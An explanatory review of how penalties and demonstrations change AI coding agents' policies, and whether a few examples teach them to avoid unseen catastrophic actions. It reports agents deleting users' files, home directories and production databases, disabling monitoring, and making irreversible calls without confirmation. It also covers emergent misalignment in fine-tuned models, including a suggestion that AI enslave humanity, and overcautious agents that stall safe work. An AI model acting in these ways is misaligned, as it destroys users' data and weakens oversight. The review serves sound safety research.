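# Whether AI agents learn to avoid unseen catastrophes from a handful of examples

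## Rare disasters and the few examples agents learn from

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses roughly the same definition, an AI system with tools that let it run code, call outside services or send messages to other agents. Nearly half of the tool use that Anthropic sampled is software engineering, so the typical agent is a coding agent. The user types a request, and the model replies with a tool call, a structured instruction such as "run this command". A program called the harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which issues the next call. One session can run to hundreds of such rounds, on the user's machine and with the user's privileges (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). A mistaken command therefore has the same effect as if the user had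 typed it.

A severe action causes great harm that the agent cannot undo, such as wiping a disk or deleting the only copy of a database. Developers have seen agents delete files and entire production databases, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, and AI companies now train agents not to do this. But training can include only a few of the many severe actions possible on a working computer. It is an open question how many of the others an agent learns to avoid from those examples.

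Training changes the agent's policy, which is the mapping, held in the model's weights, from what the agent has seen so far to the probabilities of its next actions. The policy is written π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h, where h includes the user's request, the earlier commands and their output. An agent avoids an action if its policy gives that action a very low probability in the histories where it would do harm.

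Developers have two main ways to change those probabilities. The first is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The dataset often consists of demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the right behaviour that the model learns to imitate. In a demonstration, for example, the agent might list what is in a folder and ask before emptying it. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, a grader scores the result with a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring actions more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A penalty is a negative reward.

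Most penalties are for minor mistakes. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalizes single steps of a coding agent, such as running the same command for the third time in a row or printing a fixed string that neither inspects nor changes anything. Developers can also reward good behavior. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the company trained its coding model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it left those edits alone. Agents often repeat themselves and run into other people's edits, so a developer can collect thousands of such cases, but examples of disasters are harder to find.

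### Why severe examples are few

The most obvious reason examples are scarce is that agents seldom do anything severe. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is rarely catastrophic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports a simulation of the model's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's internal use. An automated monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) at severity 3 or higher. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. This includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also disabling a monitoring system, and none of the four flagged runs that OpenAI describes is a deletion. At that rate, a developer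 would need to run about 8,000 tasks to collect five flags of any kind.

The shortage also gets worse as agents improve, since a more reliable agent produces fewer failures to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) made this argument about reinforcement learning: ordinary random sampling mostly misses extremely rare failures, so a training method that relies on it cannot guarantee much about them.

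Developers can stage disasters instead, but a convincing scene needs a machine with files on it, a history, and somebody's work to lose. Even replaying an old run is awkward because tool calls change things outside the conversation, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains. OpenAI worked around this by using a second model to simulate the tools' replies, with access to a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time, a database of earlier calls and responses, and the original run. Developers also have to think of a disaster before they can stage it, and *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) acknowledges that designers cannot foresee every catastrophic action.

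Waiting for real accidents takes little effort from developers but harms the people whose data is lost. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that must periodically hit a few pedestrians to remember that this is undesirable. The underlying problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it trains on new experience. Once an agent learns to avoid a disaster, it stops producing examples of it and may then return to the behavior that caused it.

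A human supervisor who blocks bad actions at the last moment can prevent only some disasters. *Trial without Error* (2017), which studied human intervention in video games, separates "locally avoidable" catastrophes from the rest. In the game Pong, for example, the agent can steer its paddle away just before it enters a forbidden zone. Other catastrophes have to be prevented earlier, which takes much more understanding of the environment, and the experiments left those out. When a coding agent is about to delete a folder, the loss is locally avoidable because a supervisor can still refuse the command. But if the agent switched off the backups a week before a disk failure, the data will be lost because the supervisor has no command to refuse when the disk fails.

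### Five deletions and four rules

Suppose a developer has found five runs in which a coding agent used `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. One run removed a folder of photographs to free disk space. The others removed notes, drafts, an old project that looked unused, and a dataset that the agent mistook for temporary files. The user hadn't asked for any of these deletions, and none of the deleted files had a backup. The developer penalizes all five runs.

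At least four rules fit what happened:

1. Avoid this command.
2. Avoid deleting files.
3. Avoid irreversible loss of other people's data.
4. Avoid any change not explicitly asked for.

Every one of these forbids all five actions, so an agent that followed any of them would have escaped all five penalties. A sixth deletion of the same sort would not narrow things down. The rules only come apart on cases that the training did not contain. (A network need not store any of them as a sentence. They describe how a policy might behave in new situations, and a real policy could fall between two of them, or behave one way at the command line and another way inside a database.)

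Four new cases show the differences. In the first, the agent is about to delete a user's files with a different command. In the second, it is about to drop a database table, which deletes the table and all its records. In the third, it is about to force-push in Git, a program that many software teams use to track versions of their code. This replaces the shared copy of a branch with the agent's own copy, which can remove a colleague's work. Nobody asked for any of these three actions, and nobody has a copy of what they would destroy. In the fourth case, which is harmless, the user has asked the agent to clear a build folder of files that the computer generated from the source code and can generate again.

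| What the agent learned to avoid | Deleting user files by another command | Dropping a database table | Force-pushing over a colleague's branch | Clearing a build folder on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This command | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Holds back, or finds another command |
| Deleting files | Holds back | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Holds back |
| Irreversible loss of other people's data | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back | Goes ahead |
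| Any change not explicitly asked for | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back | Goes ahead |

An agent has learned too narrowly if it still takes severe actions that a sensible person would class with the penalized ones. Deleting the same files with another command, for example, is a functional variant of the training cases because it does the same harm by different means. An agent that does this has learned a surface feature, a property that accompanies the danger in the examples but does not cause it, in this case the command's name. Software that filters an agent's commands has the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter meant to stop deletion would have to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and countless alternatives, while a single permitted program can do quite different things depending on its arguments. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic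 Action Effects* describes a database of known catastrophic pairs of situation and action, against which developers can check later agents. Used purely as a lookup, the database would be narrower still, stopping `rm -rf` only in situations where the command has already done damage.

The table and branch cases require the agent to generalize further because they belong to other hazard families, which are groups of severe actions that do harm in the same way. A force-push belongs in the same family as overwriting another person's work, and an agent that has only learned not to delete files has no reason to avoid it.

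Learning is too broad when it makes an agent refuse, stall or ask permission in situations that are safe. Whether the agent will delete the build folder tests for this error, which can also do harm. Zhong and colleagues describe users approving everything blindly or turning the checks off when a harness asks for approval too often. An agent that asks too many questions could plausibly have the same effect. An agent can also learn too broadly and too narrowly at once, since one that has learned to avoid deleting files will balk at deleting the build folder and then drop the table.

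Here, an agent has learned correctly if it avoids severe actions across hazard families and still does safe work. The rule about irreversible loss meets this standard in every column. The rule about unrequested changes does too, even though it's a poor rule, which shows that small tests can mislead. An agent fixing a bug may need to install a missing package or create a temporary file that nobody mentioned, and it gets stuck if it avoids every unrequested change. The rule also allows dangerous actions. OpenAI observes that a simple instruction like "reset the branch" can mask an operation that loses data. Because the user requested the reset, an agent following the rule would carry it out even if that destroyed a day of unsaved work.

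The better rule, to avoid deletions that cause irreversible loss, is harder to follow. Whether a loss is irreversible depends on whose files they are, whether a copy exists and what the owner wants. The agent has to check these things before deleting anything, because the command doesn't show them.

### Failing to recognise and failing to refrain

An agent may delete the wrong folder because it doesn't recognise that the action is destructive, or it may recognise this and fail to refrain. "Recognise" here means only that the model identifies the harm in its written reasoning or when asked.

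An agent can fail to recognize a catastrophic action for mundane reasons. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, on runs in which the model tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by "an honest mistake". Penalties that taught the agent to respect other people's data might do little to prevent such a slip, since the agent didn't plan to delete anyone's data.

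Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, turned the distinction into three tests, all built from the same recorded runs:

- The knowledge test describes a situation in general terms and asks whether the action is risky. In one example the user's disk is nearly full and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
- The identification test shows the actual run, with its instructions, actions and outputs, and asks the same question.
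- The execution test puts the agent into the run just before the risky step and lets it choose what to do next.

An agent that passes the identification test but fails the execution test on the same run has failed to refrain from an action it identified as risky. But the first two tests contain only risky cases, so a model that always answered "risky" would pass both.

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use a "benign twin", a harmless version of a dangerous task, to check whether an agent that declines the task has detected the danger. In one task, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and another says that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In the twin, the only change is that the tub is at 32 °C. An agent that books the twin and declines the original has detected the danger, while one that declines both may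 simply be refusing everything. An agent that books both may still have recognized the danger, so Zhou and colleagues also ask the model about the same pages and read its reasoning. *AURA-Eval* (2026) also separates whether an agent's reasoning identifies a risk from what the agent then does. In the five-deletions example, the requested clearing of a build folder serves as the benign twin.

Some cases are hard to classify. OpenAI traces much of its coding models' misbehaviour to eagerness to finish the task and an assumption that anything not explicitly prohibited is allowed. Such an agent knows it is deleting something but misjudges whether the owner minds. This looks closer to a failure of recognition, since the owner's wishes are part of what makes the deletion harmful, but one could argue it either way.

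This distinction affects how many examples an agent needs. Language models are pretrained on a lot of text about data loss. If a model can already classify dropping a table or overwriting a branch as destructive, five penalties only have to train it to act on that classification, and the training might carry over to hazards it was never penalized for. If it can't, it may need examples from each new hazard family.

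### Four views

One view is that a few examples are enough, because even narrow training can change how an agent tends to behave across many situations, including ones it wasn't trained on. Another is that agents learn only the surface features of their examples, so five penalized deletions teach them little more than to avoid a command. A third is that a few penalties make agents too cautious, so they hesitate over safe work. A fourth is that the number of examples matters less than the reason or rule behind them, so five deletions with an explanation of what was wrong could teach more than fifty without one.

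## How one penalty or one demonstration changes a policy

Each of the four views assumes something about how a training example changes a policy. For an agent that makes a single choice among a few actions, a short calculation gives the exact change.

The model gives every action b a score z_b, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π_b = exp(z_b) / (the sum of exp(z) over all actions)

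The probabilities add up to 1, so an action can only gain what others lose. (A real model scores tokens, the fragments of text from which it builds a command, but it applies the same formula to each token.)

Policy-gradient training, the basic form of reinforcement learning for language models, moves each score in proportion to the reward r times the slope of log π_a with respect to that score, where a is the action that the agent sampled. Since log π_a is z_a minus the logarithm of the sum, the slope is 1 − π_a for the sampled action's own score and −π_b for the score of any other action b. With a step size η, which sets how far one update goes, the changes are:

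- for the sampled action, z_a changes by ηr(1 − π_a)
- for every other action, z_b changes by −ηrπ_b

A penalty means r = −1. The score of the penalized action a falls by η(1 − π_a), and the score of every other action b rises by ηπ_b. The most likely alternative therefore gains the most, even if it does the same harm. A demonstration produces the same update with r = +1, except that the developer, not the agent, chooses the action.

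### Penalizing a deletion

Suppose an agent needs disk space. Its policy gives probability 0.6 to one deletion command, 0.3 to an equivalent command that deletes the same files, and 0.1 to asking the user. With η = 1, which is far larger than a real step but makes the effect visible, different training steps give these results:

| Training step | Deletion command | Equivalent command | Asking the user | Either deletion |
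|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Penalty on the deletion command | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| The same, then a penalty on the equivalent command | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Penalty on the equivalent command only | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Demonstration of asking | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The first penalty makes the targeted command less likely, but nearly all of the lost probability goes to the other command. Penalizing the other command moves the probability back, leaving the first slightly more likely than it was at the start. After both penalties, the chance of losing the files has fallen by only three percentage points.

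A demonstration works much better here because the policy is unlikely to ask. Demonstrating asking raises its score by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while penalizing a deletion raises it by only 0.1. This gap widens as the right action becomes less likely.

In the fourth row, a penalty on a destructive command makes destruction more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an output that was already unlikely, the probability moves to the model's most likely output, and most other outputs become less likely too. They found this in small language models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the models' most likely responses rose from −113 to −63, while that of nearly every other response they tracked fell.

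This is a problem for developers who stage disasters, because penalizing a scripted deletion that the agent would almost never choose causes the strongest squeezing. The risk is smaller in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent samples its own actions and the penalized ones tend to be likely. Some risk remains, though, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists the popular method GRPO among those that apply negative updates.

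GRPO also reduces the difference between penalties and demonstrations. The agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If seven attempts delete the files and receive −1 while one asks and receives 0, the one that asked is above average, so training reinforces it much as it would a demonstration. A group of eight has about a 57% chance of including at least one such attempt if the agent asks with probability 0.1, but less than a 1% chance if it asks with probability 0.001.

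### How an update spreads to other situations

So far we have assumed that each score can be changed independently. But a neural network uses the same weights to produce every score in every situation, so an update made in one situation also changes behaviour in others.

Call the weights θ, and let g be the gradient of log π(a | h), the direction in which changing the weights most increases the probability of action a in history h. A penalty on a moves the weights by −ηg. Now take some other action b in some other history h′, whose gradient is g′. To a good approximation for small steps,

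change in log π(b | h′) = −η (g · g′)

The dot product g · g′ measures how far the two gradients overlap. If it is positive, the penalty on a also makes b less likely; if it is zero, b's probability stays the same; and if it is negative, b becomes more likely. In the worked example, the gradients with respect to the three scores are (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) for the deletion command and (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) for the equivalent one. Their dot product is −0.44, so the penalty made the equivalent command more likely. It would have become less likely only if the network represented the two commands similarly enough to outweigh their competition for probability.

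This is also why the number of examples doesn't settle the matter. Several penalties add up, so the total change is −η times the sum of their overlaps. With η = 1, ten penalties that each overlap by 0.01 with a new action cut its probability by about 10%, while a single penalty with an overlap of 0.5 cuts it by about 40%. Fifty penalties with no overlap do nothing to it, and fifty with negative overlap make it worse. Five penalties on `rm -rf` could protect a database table, but only if the gradients for dropping the table point partly the same way. (The overlaps shift as the weights change, so the sum is a rough guide over a long training run. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, and report checks that support this.)

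The three factors in their general version of the formula are the push at the trained example, the overlap, and a term that converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. They illustrate it with a network that reads handwritten digits. Training on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability that the network labels a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike and their gradients overlap. The network's predictions for pictures that look quite different barely change.

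Language models behave similarly. Ren and Sutherland trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of answers that never appeared in training. Rephrasings of the rejected answers fell in probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, so some of the penalty carried over to other wordings. But the models didn't always generalize by meaning. They treated all responses written by ChatGPT as very similar, however much their content differed. If a penalty spreads by style, it could affect a harmless command that looks like the penalized one and miss a harmful command that looks different.

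*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extended the formula to reinforcement learning, where the reward multiplies each example's contribution. It split the overlap into two parts. The first depends on how similar the model's internal features are in the two situations, and its strongest effect is always on the token the model sampled in training. The second runs through the earlier layers and can connect different tokens. In two models of about 3 billion parameters, the features of unrelated samples had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

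Tomihari was explaining why rewarded outputs crowd out others, but a penalty only flips the sign, so the same explanation may apply. If it does, the first part of the overlap would make `rm` less likely across many unrelated situations, including harmless ones, without making `find -delete` less likely in any of them. Any broader lesson about lost data would have to come through the second part. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to models that refuse harmless requests, though for simplicity it follows only the first token of each answer.

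### When training towards refusal reduces refusal

Overlap can make a training signal have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The gap can widen while both log-probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's falls faster. They call a fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement", and its effect depends on which responses become more likely instead.

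Their simplest experiment used a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token. Training the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. The update moves the model along the difference between the internal vectors for the two words. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other largely removes the part that expresses disagreement, and what remains can point towards agreement.

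They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and when both responses had the same label, a separate scoring model chose between them. Since both chat models were already fairly cautious, over 70% of the pairs were two refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on unseen requests were similar. The training didn't reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drops.

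To find the cause, Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's internal vectors were for the two responses. Pairs of the same type, two refusals or two non-refusals, tended to score highest. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, whose responses contrasted most, raised refusal rates, whereas training on the full set had lowered them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that, training lowered refusal rates again. Adding an imitation term, which trains the model directly on the preferred response, also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

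Other remedies change the training objective. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves a condition that a loss must meet to reduce displacement, and introduces a new loss that reduced it in tests on a few models and datasets. For coding agents, the practical danger lies in pairs of similar responses, such as a careful question and a slightly clumsier one, because they contrast much less clearly than a question and a deletion.

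### Penalties compared with demonstrations

The penalty's weak effect in the worked example depends on the starting probabilities. If we swap two of them, so that asking starts at 0.3 and the equivalent command at 0.1, the same single penalty raises asking to 0.44 and cuts the total chance of deletion from 0.70 to 0.56.

Mathematics problems resemble this second case. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from correct attempts, which earned +1, and another only from wrong ones, which earned −1. Before this training, the model solved 63.2% of test problems on a single attempt. Rewards alone raised this to 74.1%, penalties alone to 75.7%, and GRPO, a training method that uses both, to 76.3%.

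Penalties alone also kept the model's answers varied. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 96.9% of the problems at least once. The penalty-only version matched that, while the reward-only version dropped to 91.2%. In their gradient analysis, Zhu and colleagues find the same pattern as the derivation above, except that every change is also multiplied by the probability of the sampled token. The penalty shifts probability towards alternatives to which the model already gave a high probability, which in this case were often right.

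*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) generalises from this result, arguing that it is more efficient to specify what to avoid because errors are discrete and can be listed, while good behaviour is open-ended. The first premise fails at the command line, because there are many ways to delete a file. The argument also holds only if the model already tends towards good alternatives. Even in mathematics, performance declined after hundreds of penalty-only steps, and adding rewards at a tenth of the strength of the penalties prevented this.

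The wording of the examples matters, as does whether the reward is positive or negative. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) found that training a model to disagree with descriptions of bad traits protected it from attacks with less loss of general knowledge than training it to agree with descriptions of good ones. This is not evidence for penalties, because both methods used demonstrations: the model imitated responses that the developers wanted.

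The closest test for agents comes from Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on demonstrations in a simulated office with calendar, email and task tools, where the right behaviour included asking before any irreversible step. They then continued training in four ways for 300 steps each. The control received more demonstrations. The other three received the same amount of demonstration data plus recorded mistakes, each paired with the right action at the same point. Two of the methods, unlikelihood training and negative preference optimization (NPO), directly lower the probability of the mistake, and the third was DPO. The final test was an online shop with 547 tasks and 17 tools that the model had never seen:

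| Training | Shop tasks completed | Irreversible calls without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 |
| Demonstrations only (control) | 83.7% | 24 |
| Demonstrations and unlikelihood | 62.9% | 16 |
| Demonstrations and NPO | 71.3% | 16 |
| Demonstrations and DPO | 67.1% | 5 |

Neither approach taught a general habit of asking for confirmation. On the office tools, the untrained model made 94 unconfirmed irreversible calls in 498 tasks, and a model trained on demonstrations made none. But in the shop, the demonstration-trained control paid, cancelled or refunded without asking more often than the untrained model did. DPO brought the number down to 5, but the share of tasks completed fell by almost 17 percentage points. The NPO result is uncertain because the model made 53 unconfirmed calls in a second run with a different random seed.

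The lost tasks show that penalties can also suppress correct actions that overlap with the penalized ones. One group of penalized mistakes was handling items one at a time when a single call would do. Under unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. An earlier round of training had, among other errors, penalized the whole of each bad call, including the closing marker that good calls also need. The NPO and DPO models then left 29–68% of their tool calls unclosed.

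Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the learning comes from positive examples. That holds for completing tasks, but training with DPO led to 5 unconfirmed calls, compared with 24 for the control, which suggests that negative examples can still add caution. Only three of their 19 classes of mistake concern safety, they used thousands of paired examples, and no model exceeds 4 billion parameters. The mistakes were also recorded in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how penalties on an agent's own actions would compare. The difference may be small when the situations are the same, since Anthropic has remarked that imitation and reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects.

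Developers often train agents on demonstrations first and with reinforcement learning afterwards, and the second stage can undo the first. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), demonstrations trained an agent to question patients before handling requests for prescription refills. It asked 2.8 questions on average and scored +0.195 on high-risk cases. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised the total reward, but the agent asked only 1.3 questions and its high-risk score fell to +0.032. A variant designed to credit the individual steps that earned the reward held the high-risk score at +0.205 early in training, but it finished at +0.043. Asking questions takes time, and the remaining reward favoured efficiency. A coding agent that has learned from demonstrations to ask before deleting could also lose the habit if later training rewards it for finishing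 sooner.

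## The case that few examples suffice: narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

People who think a few examples suffice expect a model to treat deleting files and dropping a database table as related from the start. Pretraining includes many stories about careful engineers, careless administrators and villains, so the model already has concepts such as harm and recklessness. Later training only has to select a cautious disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, that the model already has. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this idea, the "persona selection model", in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training brings out one of them.

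Training can be much faster when it selects a behaviour the model already has than when it teaches a new one. Suppose a model is 100 times more likely to act like a hasty worker than a careful one, and a careful worker is three times as likely as a hasty one to produce each demonstration. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration triples the odds that the model acts like the careful worker, so five multiply them by 3⁵ = 243 and raise the probability from about 1% to 71%. A careful worker also wouldn't force-push over a colleague's branch, so the model becomes less likely to do that, even though none of the examples involved Git.

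Real training needn't follow Bayes' rule, but the arithmetic shows why a few examples could be enough. Under Bayes' rule, though, examples can't change the odds between two dispositions that make those examples equally probable. This is true of the four rules in the deletion example, so the outcome depends on which rule the model favoured beforehand.

### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known evidence for this view comes from training models to do harm. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

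Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model's rate on those questions was 0%. When asked for philosophical reflections, for example, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humanity. The effect also appeared in an open model from Alibaba, according to Nature Asia's English press release.

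Betley and colleagues used two main controls. Training on secure code didn't cause the misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. They also trained on fewer distinct examples, repeating them more often to keep the number of training steps fixed, and this produced less misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other subjects too. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any one area made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously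 wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so they take the result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The result suggests that penalties could also select a disposition. However, the grader scored answers throughout training, which provided far more feedback than five penalties would.

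Six thousand bad examples is a lot, and they made up the whole dataset. When Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 but mixed in correct answers, 1,500 wrong answers (25%) were enough to cause misalignment for health advice, while code needed 4,500 (75%). A developer who adds five demonstrations of careful deletion to thousands of ordinary coding runs has a far smaller share of relevant examples.

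The examples also differ in influence, which *Nature*'s headline rates don't measure. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples could lower misalignment by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which were removed.

### Examples in the prompt

Another way to test whether a model already has a disposition is to put the examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Any broad change in behaviour must then come from something the model could already do.

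Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions with harmful answers and tested it on 64 other questions. The prompt presented the harmful answers either as demonstrations of how the assistant replies or as quoted documents to consult. The share of misaligned answers was 30 percentage points higher with demonstrations than with documents when the examples were risky financial advice, and 32 points higher when they were dangerous sports advice. The documents had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues still found gaps of 27 to 30 points after removing every test question related to money, physical risk, medicine or crime.

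Even fewer examples could be enough. For financial advice, the gap was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as Gemini refused more often.

But this happened only in some models. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 11 points for financial advice, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. Liu and colleagues also found that using a system message to instruct Gemini to treat the examples as untrusted evidence cut misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero. A few examples can therefore bring out a disposition in some models, but an instruction can override them, and their effect lasts only while they are in the prompt.

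### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad examples. They then tested each by strengthening it in the original model, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

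The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to passages in which morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

These results suggest why narrow training can change behaviour broadly. A toxic character is likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening that character helps the model reproduce the training answers. But the character also behaves badly in many other ways, and the model learns those too. Wang and colleagues found that the feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although their tests detected no misalignment at that level. A few hundred examples may therefore begin to shift a model's disposition without visibly changing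 its behaviour.

Soligo and colleagues offer a different kind of explanation in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). A model could fit a set of bad medical answers by becoming harmful in general, or by becoming harmful only about medicine. They argue that the general solution is more efficient, because it fits the examples with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable, because small disturbances to the weights worsen the fit less.

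Suppose that moving the weights one unit in a "generally harmful" direction raises the log-odds of a bad medical answer by 2, while moving them one unit in a "harmful about medicine" direction raises the log-odds by 1. Raising the log-odds by 4 then takes two units in the first direction or four in the second, so the first is more efficient. Gradient descent follows the steeper slope, so it moves the weights mostly in the generally harmful direction. The dataset contains no examples of good behaviour outside medicine that would counteract this.

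Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a solution that caused less misalignment outside finance. No schedule produced a model that fitted the examples equally well and was meaningfully better aligned elsewhere. But the search was limited because they varied only the schedule, and every run may have settled on the same solution.

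The two explanations are compatible, since a persona feature could make the general solution efficient. Neither guarantees that safety training will generalize well. The bad answers about medicine have little in common besides being harmful, so learning to be harmful in general is an efficient way to fit them. Five penalized uses of `rm -rf` also share a command name, and learning to avoid that name may take a smaller change than learning to be careful. Training would then produce the narrow solution because it is more efficient, as the broad one was in these experiments.

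### How far the change spreads

Several papers from 2026 challenge the idea that narrow training simply switches the model to a different character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted where misalignment would appear before they trained the models. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of the prompt lay from the average representation of the training prompts. Prompts further from that average drew less harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation for single answers is probably weaker, because they averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer.

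The format of the examples mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, and the rewritten datasets caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. They also found that training on advice and training on insecure code changed models in different internal directions. In one model, removing the "misalignment direction" found with insecure code made a version trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

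They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. As further evidence, they note that when a prompt tells a model to be evil, its answers do not depend on distance in this way. This counts against a complete switch of persona, but a persona that is more active in some contexts than others could produce the same pattern. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) keeps the idea of personas and reports a similar result, that a behaviour spreads less when the model learns it in a context further from its default persona.

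The kind of task also limits how far misalignment spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They trained models on bad answers from one combination and tested them on all the others. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject with the same task than to a new task with the same subject. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a harmful medical summary.

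Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a formula for the spread from one subject to another. If p is the rate of a behaviour in the training subject and q is its rate in a new one, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a normal curve, and α and β are constants for each pair of subjects. With the made-up values α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a behaviour that appears in 50% of answers in the training subject would appear in 31% in the new one. At 90% it would appear in 61%, and at 99% in 81%.

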